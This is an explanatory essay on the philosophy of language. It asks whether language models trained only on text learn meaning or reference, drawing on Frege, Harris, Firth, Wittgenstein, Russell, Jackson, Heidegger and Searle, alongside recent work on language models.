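# Representing the World and Revealing It: Philosophy of Language and What Language Models Learn from Text

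## Form, meaning and how a language model learns from text

"The kettle is hot" is about a particular kettle, and its truth depends on that kettle's temperature. A person in the kitchen can check by touching the kettle, but a language model has only the sentence. A language model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. It has processed this sentence and many like it, and it can continue them fluently, for example by adding that the water has just boiled. Philosophers of language, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what a system trained only on such sentences has learned.

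The disagreement starts from a distinction between form and meaning. Form is the observable side of language, the strings of marks or sounds and their patterns. Meaning is what an expression conveys or is about. Someone who reads no English could copy out "the kettle is hot" and notice that "cold" sometimes replaces "hot", yet not know that the sentence is about a vessel for boiling water. A text-only model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, receives only form. Whether it can learn meaning from form depends partly on what meaning is.

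### Sense, reference and truth conditions

One candidate is reference, the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it picks out. On the simplest theory, the meaning of the name "Venus" is just the planet Venus. The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the standard case against this theory in *On Sense and Reference* (1892). "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name Venus. If the meaning of a name were only what it refers to, "the morning star is the evening star" would mean the same as "the morning star is the morning star". But astronomers had to discover that the first sentence is true, while anyone can accept the second without looking at the sky.

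Frege answered that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The sense contains the "mode of presentation" of the thing named. One name presents Venus as a light in the morning sky, the other as a light in the evening sky. Under the test given in the University of Notre Dame's *Frege's theory of sense*, two sentences differ in sense if a rational person who understands both could take some attitude, such as belief, to one and not to the other.

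Frege distinguished the sense of an expression from the private mental picture a person may associate with it. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) retells his comparison with a telescope pointed at the moon. The moon corresponds to the reference, the image inside the telescope to the sense, and the image on an observer's retina to that observer's private idea. A phrase can also have a sense but no reference. Anyone can understand "the celestial body most distant from the earth", though it is doubtful that the phrase refers to anything. Frege held that people who know a language well enough can grasp the senses of its words, and a large body of text might supply that familiarity. Reference looks harder to learn from text, since it connects words to things outside language, such as a planet or a kettle.

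A whole sentence has truth conditions, which are the way things would have to be for it to be true. "The kettle is hot", on a given occasion, is true if and only if the kettle in question is hot at that time. A speaker can know this without knowing whether the kettle is hot. The occasion matters because the words alone don't determine which kettle is meant. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "The cat is sleeping", where "the cat" referred on one November afternoon to a cat named Lola. A sentence can have truth conditions even if one of its phrases refers to nothing. Bertrand Russell, as Schüle explains, analysed "the present King of France is bald" as three claims: somebody is now King of France, at most one person is, and whoever is King of France is bald. France has no king, so the sentence is false, but it is still intelligible.

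Frege called the sense of a sentence a thought and took the sentence's reference to be its truth value. He called the advance from the thought to the truth value "judgment", and this advance is what gives knowledge. A person can make that advance for a sentence about the kettle by touching the kettle, while a text-only model can at best rely on other sentences.

### The distributional hypothesis

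Patterns of form carry information about meaning. The distributional hypothesis holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar linguistic contexts. For example, "cat" and "dog" both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet". In *Distributional Structure*, the American linguist Zellig Harris (1954) defined the distribution of an element as the sum of its environments, an environment being the other elements that occur around it in an actual utterance. He proposed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" share almost all their environments, apart from odd sentences such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor under a fancier name. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share far fewer. Harris was concerned with how often each word occurred in such environments, not with whether a sentence stayed true when "lawyer" replaced "oculist".

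An invented example with small numbers makes the method concrete. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, describes the usual set-up, a table with a row and a column for every word, in which each cell records how often one word occurs near another, say within four words on either side. Suppose that a program has counted as follows:

| | hot | water | expensive | court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
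| kettle | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| teapot | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| lawyer | 0 | 10 | 40 | 80 |

Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that we can treat as an arrow in four-dimensional space. We compare two rows by multiplying them column by column and adding the products, which gives their dot product. For "kettle" and "teapot" it is 4×4 + 8×7 + 1×4 + 0×0 = 76. For "kettle" and "lawyer" it is 4×0 + 8×10 + 1×40 + 0×80 = 120. By this measure, "kettle" is more similar to "lawyer" than to "teapot", but only because "lawyer" is more common in this text and so has larger counts.

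Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors fixes this. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives √(16 + 64 + 1) = 9 for "kettle", √(16 + 49 + 16) = 9 for "teapot" and √(100 + 1600 + 6400) = 90 for "lawyer". The quotient is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For counts, the cosine runs from 0, when the words share no contexts, to 1, when their contexts occur in the same proportions.

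| Pair | Dot product | Product of lengths | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| kettle, teapot | 76 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.94 |
| teapot, lawyer | 230 | 9 × 90 = 810 | 0.28 |
| kettle, lawyer | 120 | 9 × 90 = 810 | 0.15 |

"Teapot" is somewhat closer to "lawyer" than "kettle" is, because this text describes both teapots and lawyers as expensive. The program has separated kitchenware from the legal profession without any sensory input. It did not need English either, since the cosines would be the same if each word were replaced by its own code number. Real systems use far more text and up to thousands of dimensions, and their vectors reproduce a good deal of human behaviour. They place "cord" near "string" and far from "smile", as people do, and they match the finding that people respond faster to "doctor" when it comes just after "hospital".

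However, a cosine measures a relation between words, and a figure such as 0.94 cannot teach anyone what a kettle is. Opposites can also have a high cosine. "Hot" and "cold", for example, occur in much the same surroundings because most things that can be hot can also be cold. Harris thought that distribution gives a rough measure of how far two words differ in meaning, but he denied that it fully defines the meaning of either. He also denied that form and meaning have the same structure. A person's store of meanings grows over the years while the language stays fairly constant, and people have feelings that they cannot easily express in the words available to them.

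Textbooks usually sum up the hypothesis with a line from the British linguist J. R. Firth, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". In *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory* (1957), where the line appears, Firth is discussing collocation, the habitual pairing of one word with others, and his example is "ass", as in "you silly ass". In English sentences, "milk" habitually occurs with "cow" but not with "tigress", and Firth took this to indicate part of the meaning of "cow". But he also placed every text in a "context of situation", which includes the people present, their actions, the objects around them and the effect of the words. Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?* (2022), therefore find two divergent theories in Harris and Firth, one about how linguistic form works internally and the other about words in a wider setting. A body of text preserves the verbal part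 of Firth's contexts but loses most of the rest, so his line supports learning from text alone less than its use in textbooks suggests.

Sahlgren (2008), in *The Distributional Hypothesis*, makes the much stronger claim that, under the assumptions of the distributional approach, distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning. Anyone who counts reference as part of meaning can accept that this conclusion follows from the assumptions but reject the assumptions.

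### Next-token prediction, vectors and activations

Large language models generalise the distributional method, though nobody fills in their vectors by counting. The software first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each point in the text the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the kettle is" it might give 0.2 to "hot", 0.1 to "on" and next to nothing to "Tuesday". The product of such probabilities is the probability of a whole text:

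P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ is the first token, T is the number of tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". To generate text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

Older language models calculated probabilities from counts of short word sequences. As Schüle notes, a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows some 10⁵⁰ ten-word sequences. Almost none of them occur in any actual text, so these models typically used only about the previous three words. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called its weight. It avoids the problem by giving every token its own vector, called an embedding. If "kettle" and "teapot" have similar embeddings, then training on "the kettle is hot" also raises the probability of "the teapot is hot", even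 if no one ever wrote that sentence.

Training sets the embeddings and the weights together. At each position the system computes a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token was "hot" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model now gives "hot" a probability of 0.25, the loss falls to about 1.39. Training repeats this process over what may be trillions of words. It scores each prediction only against the next token in the text, without checking whether the text is true.

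After training, the weights stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, change with every input. Most current models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer updates a token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The word "play" therefore has one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play", whereas a simple table of counts would give it a single row. Schüle writes that a vector by itself is "just a bunch of numbers". It represents something only through its relations to the other vectors in the space.

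Language models learn linguistic form well. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reviews experiments with openings such as "The keys to the cabinet __". Modern models are sensitive to the subject, "keys", whereas a learner that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would continue with "is". Models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side still get the agreement right when many words come between them. Results on new sentence structures are mixed. In tests with artificial data, standard transformers recombined known words in familiar structures almost perfectly but failed almost completely on structures absent from their training, such as deeper nesting of prepositional phrases. Later work traced some of that failure to quirks in the tests.

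Grammar is only a part of form. Firth made up a sentence in which a woman "turned the kettle out to boil two fires". The sentence is grammatical, but it describes something that could not happen. A model that predicts text well has to give such a continuation a very low probability, so its skill with form begins to resemble knowledge about kettles.

### From pretraining to post-training

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given a question about kettles, for example, it may continue with another question about kettles, as if the text were a quiz.

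Post-training is the later training of a model on examples, human preferences or task rewards. Developers typically begin with prompts paired with good responses, from which the model learns the conventions of conversation. People then rank alternative responses, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they prefer. Many developers also reward a model for results that a program can check, such as the right answer to a sum.

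Post-training uses human rankings and task rewards, which depend on someone's judgment that an answer is honest or helpful, or on a test that the answer has to pass. These signals differ from the next word of a text, so a chatbot that has gone through post-training is no longer strictly a text-only model. Schüle thinks this makes little difference to its semantics. In his view, such training steers the output and leaves the internal representations largely unchanged, and earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. That is fair evidence that the abilities do not depend on post-training, though post-training may still add something. Millière and Buckner report the contrary view of Mollo and Millière, that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world.

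The objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. A program that learns only to predict text may, as a by-product, learn to translate or to solve mathematical problems. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue that language models only predict tokens, and therefore do not understand, because developers train them to predict tokens. That argument also overlooks post-training. Rejecting it does not establish that a model understands anything. Researchers still have to examine the trained model, for instance by testing whether its activations represent things outside the text.

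### Two questions

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns only from form has "a priori no way to learn meaning", and they supported this claim with a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on an underwater cable. Their opponents draw on other theories of meaning, mathematics and experiments with trained models.

Whether representing the world in words reveals it is a question about human writers as much as about machines. Revealing something may mean conveying facts about it, giving direct acquaintance with it, or showing it as something that matters to someone. A reader can learn from "The kettle is hot" that the kettle is hot, but a reader who has never felt heat will not learn from the sentence what heat feels like.

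## What philosophers mean by representing the world and by revealing it

To represent something is to stand for it in a way that can be wrong. The sentence "The kettle is on the stove" represents the kettle as being on the stove even when the kettle is in the cupboard. But the sentence could reveal where the kettle is only if it is true, so representing and revealing need separate accounts.

### Propositions as pictures

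The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave an account of how sentences represent in his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). His notebooks mention a Paris law court that used dolls and models to represent a car accident. Each model stands for a person or a vehicle, and the arrangement of the models represents the people and vehicles as arranged in the same way. The lawyers can also set out a collision that never took place, as long as real cars could have been arranged that way.

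Wittgenstein thought that sentences work like this too. In the simplest ones, which he called elementary propositions, names stand for objects, and the way the names are related represents how the objects are related. In "The kettle is on the stove", the words "kettle" and "stove" stand on either side of "is on", and that fact represents the kettle as being on the stove, even though one word isn't on top of the other.

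On this theory, all other propositions are combinations of elementary ones, and their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. Let p be "the kettle is on the stove" and q be "the lamp is lit". These are stand-ins, since Wittgenstein never gave an example of an elementary proposition. There are four possibilities: both are true, only p is, only q is, or neither is. "p and q" excludes three of them and "p or q" excludes one. "p or not p" excludes none, so it gives no information about the kettle. With n elementary propositions there are 2ⁿ possibilities, and the ones a proposition allows determine its content.

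Wittgenstein thought that a picture must share what he called logical form with what it depicts. The sentence about the kettle has this form because its parts can combine in the way that a kettle and a stove can. A proposition can represent any situation that shares its form, but he held that it can only show the form itself, not state it. If somebody tries to state it by saying "a kettle is an object", the sentence does not pick out one possible situation from among others, and anyone who could not already use "kettle" as a name for an object would learn nothing from it. Wittgenstein thought we would have to stand outside logic to state logical form.

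Bertrand Russell, in his introduction to the English edition, suggested a way round this. A second language could describe the structure of the first, a third could describe the second, and so on without end. Logicians now do this routinely for particular languages. Russell's suggestion only partly answers Wittgenstein, because each new language has its own form, which it does not describe. Another difficulty led Wittgenstein to revise the theory. Elementary propositions were supposed to be independent, so that any of them could be true whether or not the others were. But if a point in the visual field is red, it cannot also be green, and he failed to find an analysis that explained this by logical combination alone.

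The theory still distinguishes two things a learner needs: the arrangement of the names, which a text preserves, and the link between each name and its object, which the arrangement does not supply. The *Tractatus* notes that we can understand a new sentence without explanation, but that the meanings of names have to be explained to us. A text-only model receives a great many new sentences, but the only explanations of names it gets are more sentences. It may still learn some of what sentences show, since a good predictor gives low probability to nonsense. But probability is different from logical possibility, since a sentence like "The kettle is on the moon" is rare but logically well formed.

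### Conveying facts

The three senses of "reveal" are conveying facts, acquaintance, and disclosure (showing something as mattering to someone). This report uses the division to organize the literature, but the philosophers discussed below do not share it. For each sense, we can ask whether text reveals the world to a language model during training, and whether the model's output reveals the world to a reader.

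Conveying facts means putting someone in a position to know truths. Russell explained how words can do this for things we have never encountered. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* (1911), he says that we are acquainted with an object when we are directly aware of it, without inference. We know an object by description when we know that exactly one thing has a certain property. If people can be directly aware of themselves, Bismarck was acquainted with himself. The rest of us know him by description, for example as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. We can know a good deal about him this way, and nearly all history and geography is knowledge by description.

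Russell thought that such knowledge always rests ultimately on acquaintance. He held that we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with all its constituents. For him these were experiences such as patches of colour, along with general qualities and relations, rather than people or kettles. We can understand "the first Chancellor of the German Empire" because we can spell it out, step by step, in terms of things we are directly aware of.

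If the principle is true and a text-only model is acquainted with nothing, the model understands no proposition and knows no facts. It could still convey facts to its readers, as a printed encyclopaedia does without knowing anything. But the principle is very demanding. People blind from birth use colour words sensibly, and it would be odd to say that they understand nothing when they hear that blood is red.

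For the reader, then, a language model conveys facts if its statements are true and the reader has good reason to rely on them. It fails when it invents a court case or a reference, and also when it is right by luck, for example if it names the correct capital of a country but would have named another city had the question been worded differently. For the model itself, the natural test is whether it can use information from the text to reach conclusions the text does not state. A system that has learned that boiling water scalds should be able to work out, however the question is phrased, that a child must not hold a cup just filled from the kettle. This test measures usable information, and whether passing it amounts to knowledge depends on principles like Russell's.

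### Acquaintance

Russell distinguished knowing truths about a colour from knowing the colour itself. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he says that someone looking at a shade could be told many truths about it without coming to know the shade itself any better, because they already know it completely by seeing it.

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson built an argument on a similar thought in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world through a black-and-white television. She specialises in vision and comes to know every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes and call them red. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he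 concluded that some facts are not physical.

Jackson used the argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but he later gave the argument up. The question about words depends only on the argument's first step, the claim that Mary learns something when she leaves the room. If she does, no number of true sentences about colour could have taught it to her. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects this first step in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He imagines that Mary's captors try to trick her with a bright blue banana and that she notices at once, because she knows exactly how a blue thing would affect her nervous system. He argues that we find it obvious she would learn something only because we fail to imagine what knowing every physical fact would be like.

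Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis accepted that Mary gains something but denied that it is a fact. According to Lewis's *What Experience Teaches* (1988), she gains the ability to recognise red on sight, imagine it and remember it. Lessons do not give people these abilities, just as reading a manual does not teach someone to ride a bicycle. This explains why Mary still lacked something after her reading, without assuming that there are non-physical facts.

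In *Phenomenal Knowledge* (1994), Earl Conee objected that someone can have the knowledge without the abilities. A person who cannot visualise anything could still know what it is like to see red while staring at a red tomato. Being able to recognise the shade later also seems unnecessary, since people can see finer differences between shades than they can remember. Conee proposes that Mary gains acquaintance with the quality, which is neither a new fact nor a skill. Other philosophers say that Mary learns an old fact under a new mode of presentation, like someone who learns the second of Frege's two names for Venus. On all of these accounts except Dennett's, Mary's library left something out.

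The boldest view of how much experience itself teaches is what Mark Johnston, in *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992), called Revelation, the thesis that an ordinary visual experience of canary yellow fully reveals the intrinsic nature of canary yellow. Johnston took this to be part of what we ordinarily believe about colour, but he thought it conflicted with other things we believe. We also suppose that a canary's being yellow helps explain why it looks yellow to us. The properties that explain this seem to be facts about how surfaces reflect light, which took scientists a long time to discover and which nobody can learn just by looking at a canary. If Revelation is false, seeing yellow still gives us something that a description does not, but it may leave out part of yellow's nature that a description could supply.

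To succeed in this sense, a language model would have to be directly aware of a quality such as redness. Talking correctly about red is no evidence of this awareness, because Mary could do that before she left the room. The ability account offers a more practical test, which involves showing the system some coloured things and seeing whether it picks out the red ones. A text-only model cannot take this test because it cannot receive images. A model with a camera could pass, but on Conee's and Jackson's views this would leave open whether the model was aware of anything. A model's description can remind readers of a colour they have seen but cannot introduce them to one they haven't, and the same is true of a poem or textbook by a human writer.

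### Disclosure

A person walking through a building normally perceives a door straight away as something for going in and out, without first seeing a rectangular panel on hinges and working out its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heidegger on Language* attributes this example to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger called such practical meanings "significations" and held that they come before language and that words "accrue" to them later. On this early view, a text would be a record of meanings that people already had from dealing with things like doors and kettles.

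Heidegger later changed his view, or at least his vocabulary. In his own copy of *Being and Time*, he wrote "Untrue" beside the claim that language rests on prior significations. In his later essays, he says that language first discloses beings as beings and has the power to form a world. A "world" here is an order of significance within which things can show up as one thing or another, not the collection of all the things that exist.

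Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, uses this distinction to divide theories of language into two families. Enframing theories, which he also calls designative, describe human life and its purposes first, then treat language as a tool for labelling and communicating what is already there. Constitutive theories hold that language makes some human purposes and feelings possible. Two people can live together without words, but they can hardly be spouses or fellow citizens without a language in which those relations have a place. Indignation also depends on language, because it involves seeing what somebody did as an injustice as well as being angry about it.

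The idea that language forms the world seems to threaten realism, the view that the world is largely as it is whatever we say about it. Kettles, for example, might not have had temperatures before anyone could say so. The philosopher Cristina Lafont reads Heidegger as holding that our natural language determines in advance what we can encounter, so that experience can never correct it. On that reading the worry is justified, but the view is very hard to believe, since people learn new words and revise old ones after encountering things that surprise them. Most scholars reject Lafont's interpretation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They take Heidegger to mean that language organises how things can appear to us, without producing the things. Taylor goes further and reads Heidegger as an "uncompromising realist", for whom language is meant to disclose things correctly.

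Taylor's examples suggest how the two views can fit together. There would be no spouses without the institution of marriage and the language that goes with it. But given the institution, whether two people are married is a matter of fact, and they can be wrong about it. The temperature of a kettle does not depend on language even that much. Language instead gives us a reason to care about the temperature, for example because guests are waiting for tea.

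It is also unclear how far disclosure depends on ordinary language. The later Heidegger often uses "language" to mean the underlying order of significance, and he insists that its essence is nothing linguistic. Interpreters known as pragmatists conclude that practical skill is the basic way a world is disclosed, and that ordinary speech depends on this skill. Others reply that talk pervades practical life so thoroughly that the two cannot be separated. If the pragmatists are right, a text-only model lacks what discloses a world, because it has never had to carry out practical tasks such as going through a door. If ordinary language itself discloses a world, the model has at least been trained on the right material.

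Heimann (2026), in *Violent Hermeneutics*, argues that language models reproduce part of Heidegger's account. For Heidegger, to understand is to take something *as* something, and Heimann compares this with the way a model places each token by its relations to other tokens. To illustrate how these relations shift, he gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model a pastiche of detective fiction containing the phrase "neon loneliness", and the model's vector for "neon" became more similar to its vector for "loneliness". This is a single illustration of something transformers do with every text. The comparison is weakest for Heidegger's example of the door, because taking a door as something for going out relates it to a person who wants to leave, and not only to other words. Heimann himself limits the comparison, saying that the model performs a kind of "worlding" when prompted but has "no inner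 world".

As a learner, a model would succeed in the disclosive sense only if things mattered to it. A system that wrote "the guests are waiting" in all the right places would still fail if nothing was at stake for it. It would be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model had succeeded. A model can succeed much more easily as a source for readers. If someone reads a generated paragraph about a neighbour's grief and afterwards sees the neighbour's bad temper differently, the text has disclosed something to that reader, whether or not anything mattered to the system that produced it.

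### Does the success of language models show that language does not describe?

Some recent writers use language models as evidence about language itself. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz gives the most radical version of this argument in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026). Barenholtz asks us to imagine that archaeologists find clay tablets in an unknown script, and someone produces an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. This would be a remarkable discovery about the tablets, but we could still ask what the symbols mean. Barenholtz points out that we are now in that situation with our own language. A model places "red" near "orange", "blood" and "firetruck" without having seen any of them, and it can talk even though it stores only such relations.

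Barenholtz says this is possible because language contains enough structure to continue itself, a property he calls autogeneration. The abstract of his talk for the Wolfram Institute, *Nature's Memory*, presents autogeneration as a fundamental principle of language and not just a programming technique. The process is "non-Markovian", meaning each step depends on what came earlier and not only on the present state. He thinks people probably produce speech the same way, and concludes that words do not get their meaning by pointing to reality.

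The first part of the argument is sound, since models do produce coherent text without sensory contact with the things it mentions. Fluency therefore doesn't require acquaintance. But it does not follow that the text fails to describe anything. A program could learn to predict the later entries in a printed tide table from the earlier ones without any data about the sea. The table is still about the sea, and captains can use it to avoid running aground. Its entries are predictable because the tides follow the movements of the moon and the sun. Some of the structure in ordinary text may also come from regularities in the world. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan and colleagues (2026) draw almost the opposite conclusion from Barenholtz's. They argue that a powerful enough learner exposed to language acquires a compressed model of the world, because generations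 of speakers have built useful abstractions into their words.

Barenholtz's positive account of meaning also seems to imply that language describes the world after all. According to John Bishop, in a reply posted beneath the essay, Barenholtz thinks a statement's meaning lies in its capacity to generate suitable further language, imagery and perceptual confirmation. "There is a chair in the living room" would then lead a hearer to expect to see a chair there, and that expectation would fail if the room were empty. A statement that creates expectations we can check against the room looks very much like a description of the room.

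A different objection comes from the work of the Oxford linguist Roy Harris (not Zellig Harris), who held that meaning arises only when particular people use signs to coordinate what they are doing at a particular moment. *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026) applies this view to the clay tablets. The tablets are an archive, and their predictive structure is real and important, but it is different from the living use of language that produced them. So the fact that text continues itself doesn't show that language is nothing more than self-continuation. People can still learn from an archive, as they often do from the letters of the dead, although they usually know the language first.

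Barenholtz has allies among literary theorists. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel regards the demand that words correspond to things as a prejudice of Western philosophy, which he calls logocentrism. His main example is the dictionary, where looking up a word leads only to more words. The example supports him less than it seems to, because people can use a dictionary only if they already understand some of its words. The dispute is about what a dictionary would be to someone who understood none of them.

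### A world of its own, or the same world

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi gives language models more credit. In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), she argues that their output is "synthetic" in Immanuel Kant's sense. Kant used "synthesis" for the mind's activity of combining many separate representations into one. Fazi thinks that a language model also has to combine what it processes into a more or less stable whole, and that this whole is a reality made of representations. Because a text-only model has no senses, she holds that it does not refer to anything outside itself and that the world it has is internal to the model. For example, it can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

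Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, agrees that models produce real language by synthesis but denies that they have separate worlds. He relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1974 argument against conceptual relativism, the idea that different peoples or periods might organise reality in ways closed to one another. Davidson identified a conceptual scheme with a language, or a set of languages that translate into each other, so two schemes are completely different only if neither can be translated into the other. But our evidence that something is a language at all is that we can make sense of some of it. We could therefore never have grounds for saying both that something is a language and that it is wholly closed to us. We can recognise partial differences, but only against a background of agreement.

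We understand what language models write, and we catch their mistakes. When we call a statement about Paris mistaken, we are taking it to be about Paris. Denson infers that a model's words are about the same world as ours. He traces this connection to the many people who wrote the training text, whose beliefs collectively shape the output even though the model does not preserve each one.

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi (2025) replied that she is not a conceptual relativist. She also thinks Davidson misdescribed the philosophers of science he was attacking. Thomas Kuhn, for example, later said that theories resist comparison only in particular groups of terms, not as wholes. Fazi still holds that a model constructs "a representational world within", though she stresses that the unity in question belongs to a structure, not a self.

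Davidson's argument works against one reading of Fazi's claim. If a "world within" were a system of content that nobody outside could understand, we would have no reason to call it language. But her claim may mean only that the model organises what it has learned without sensory contact with things, which is true of every text-only model by definition. On that reading, it is compatible with Denson's conclusion. A cartographer who never left home could draw a coast from sailors' reports, and the result would still be a map of that coast. To show that a model refers to nothing outside itself, Fazi would need a further argument that reference requires senses.

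Denson's position also has a gap. Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences a speaker holds true and works out their meaning from the circumstances in which the speaker accepts them, but Denson grants that we usually do not credit a language model with holding anything true. So the argument establishes that readers can interpret the model's output as being about the shared world, which is enough for the model to convey facts to them. It does not settle whether anything inside the model is about that world.

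### What a language model is a model of

Philosophers of science have long asked what makes a model, such as a map or a set of equations, represent one thing and not another. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant sorts their answers into three groups and applies each to language models.

On content views, a model represents what it resembles in structure. A very inaccurate map of Lisbon is a problem for such views, because it is still a map of Lisbon despite the poor resemblance. On intention views, a model represents whatever its users take it to represent. But someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it, and their intention does not make it a map of Brussels. Ruyant prefers norm views, on which a model represents whatever it can appropriately be used to draw conclusions about. Its makers, institutions or settled practice establish which uses are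 appropriate.

He then argues that language models do not represent the world directly. His reasons are these:

- Some models split "undesired" into the tokens "und", "es" and "ired", and such pieces do not stand for anything in the world.
- Developers train the models on texts. A system trained on data about molecules represents molecules, so a system trained on texts should represent something linguistic.
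- The makers call them models of language, and not models of the world.

According to Ruyant, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts. Its makers decide what is appropriate when they filter the training data and reward some answers over others. A conversation with a chatbot is a fiction in which the user imagines how such an exchange would go. The fiction can become real when a person adopts the text, for example by sending it as a letter, much as an engineer's imagined bridge becomes real when somebody builds it.

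None of the three reasons is conclusive. The letters of the alphabet don't stand for things either, yet written English describes the world. The source of the data doesn't settle the matter, since meteorologists fit their models to instrument readings and the models represent the weather. Ruyant could fairly answer that instruments respond regularly to the weather, whereas people write whatever they like, but that is a difference in reliability. As for the name, his own theory gives weight to settled practice, and many people now consult chatbots to find out about the world. He classes this as misuse that vendors encourage, but on a norm view, a use that makers design for and the public adopts is hard to distinguish from a proper one. Post-training makes the distinction even harder to draw. If developers reward answers for being correct, then truth is among the norms that define an appropriate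 text, and a model of appropriate texts will be an indirect guide to facts, though its accuracy has to be checked.

Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, ask a narrower question and reach a more favourable answer. They start from points on which philosophers of science largely agree. Scientific models are approximate and incomplete, may contain features that represent nothing, and can be accurate without representing causes. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the solar system predicted the positions of the planets to several significant figures. Johannes Kepler's model was better, and it also captured what has to happen given the arrangement of the orbits, such as Venus showing a full set of phases like the Moon's. But it described only the motions, not the force that causes them.

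Ladyman and Nefdt call information about what can, must or would happen "modal structure". They argue that language models capture some of the modal structure of language, because their predictions of which expressions are possible and likely extend well beyond the texts they were trained on. One network they cite got subject-verb agreement right 99 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent of the time with up to four distracting nouns between the subject and the verb. Other networks assign a low probability to a word that fills a position English grammar requires to be empty, such as the place after "met" in "Who did Linda say Vinesh met?" Linguists can learn something about language from such results even if the network works quite differently from a human speaker. Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Ptolemy's system, which had the Earth at the centre, and Kepler's.

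There are two main objections. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky study a system of grammar in the speaker's mind, and the philosopher Gabe Dupre argues that this system differs in kind from anything observable in speech or writing. People drop subjects and lose track of long sentences for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar, so a perfect predictor of text might have learned the wrong thing. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that prediction is unlikely to uncover the mental mechanism, but reply that the patterns in text cannot be wholly unrelated to grammar, or most of computational linguistics would be irrelevant to language. The second objection comes from Birhane and McGann (2024), who deny in *Large Models of What?* that "a natural language" is a distinct and complete thing whose essential features a system could capture. This is a stronger objection to the claim that a network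 has modelled English as a whole than to the claim that it has captured some regularities in how people write it.

Ruyant complicates this by noting that a model's answers about the planets will also include the fact that astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, which is not part of the meaning of "planet". Someone who wants a model of language alone doesn't need such facts, but they are the interesting part for someone asking whether text conveys the world. Ladyman and Nefdt leave open whether the structure of language already carries information about things beyond language.

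## Thought experiments against learning meaning from form, and the reply from conceptual role

Fluent readers cannot see a familiar word as only marks, so they find it hard to judge how much of what they understand from a text is in the text itself. Philosophers and linguists have tried to avoid this problem with thought experiments about someone who has only the marks.

### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

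In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room full of baskets of Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese but has a rule book he can read. When people outside pass in a string of characters, he looks up the shapes in the book and passes back the string it prescribes. To the Chinese speakers outside, this looks like a perfect conversation, but Searle understands none of it. A computer running a program also follows rules for handling symbols, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

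*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) reviews the main replies. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand. He also imagined a gymnasium full of people exchanging symbols, and claimed that neither they nor the gymnasium would understand Chinese. Another reply was to put the computer inside a robot that can see and move. Searle thought this made no difference, because the camera's signals would reach the computer as more symbols, or "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it.

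The gymnasium proves little, because a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in the speaker's brain does. The memorised rule book is harder to assess, though a defender of the systems reply can say that a man who runs a program in his head need not be aware of everything the program achieves. The room is also limited as a thought experiment about learning, because Searle never learns anything in it. Somebody else wrote the rules, and Searle assumes from the start that they produce perfect conversation.

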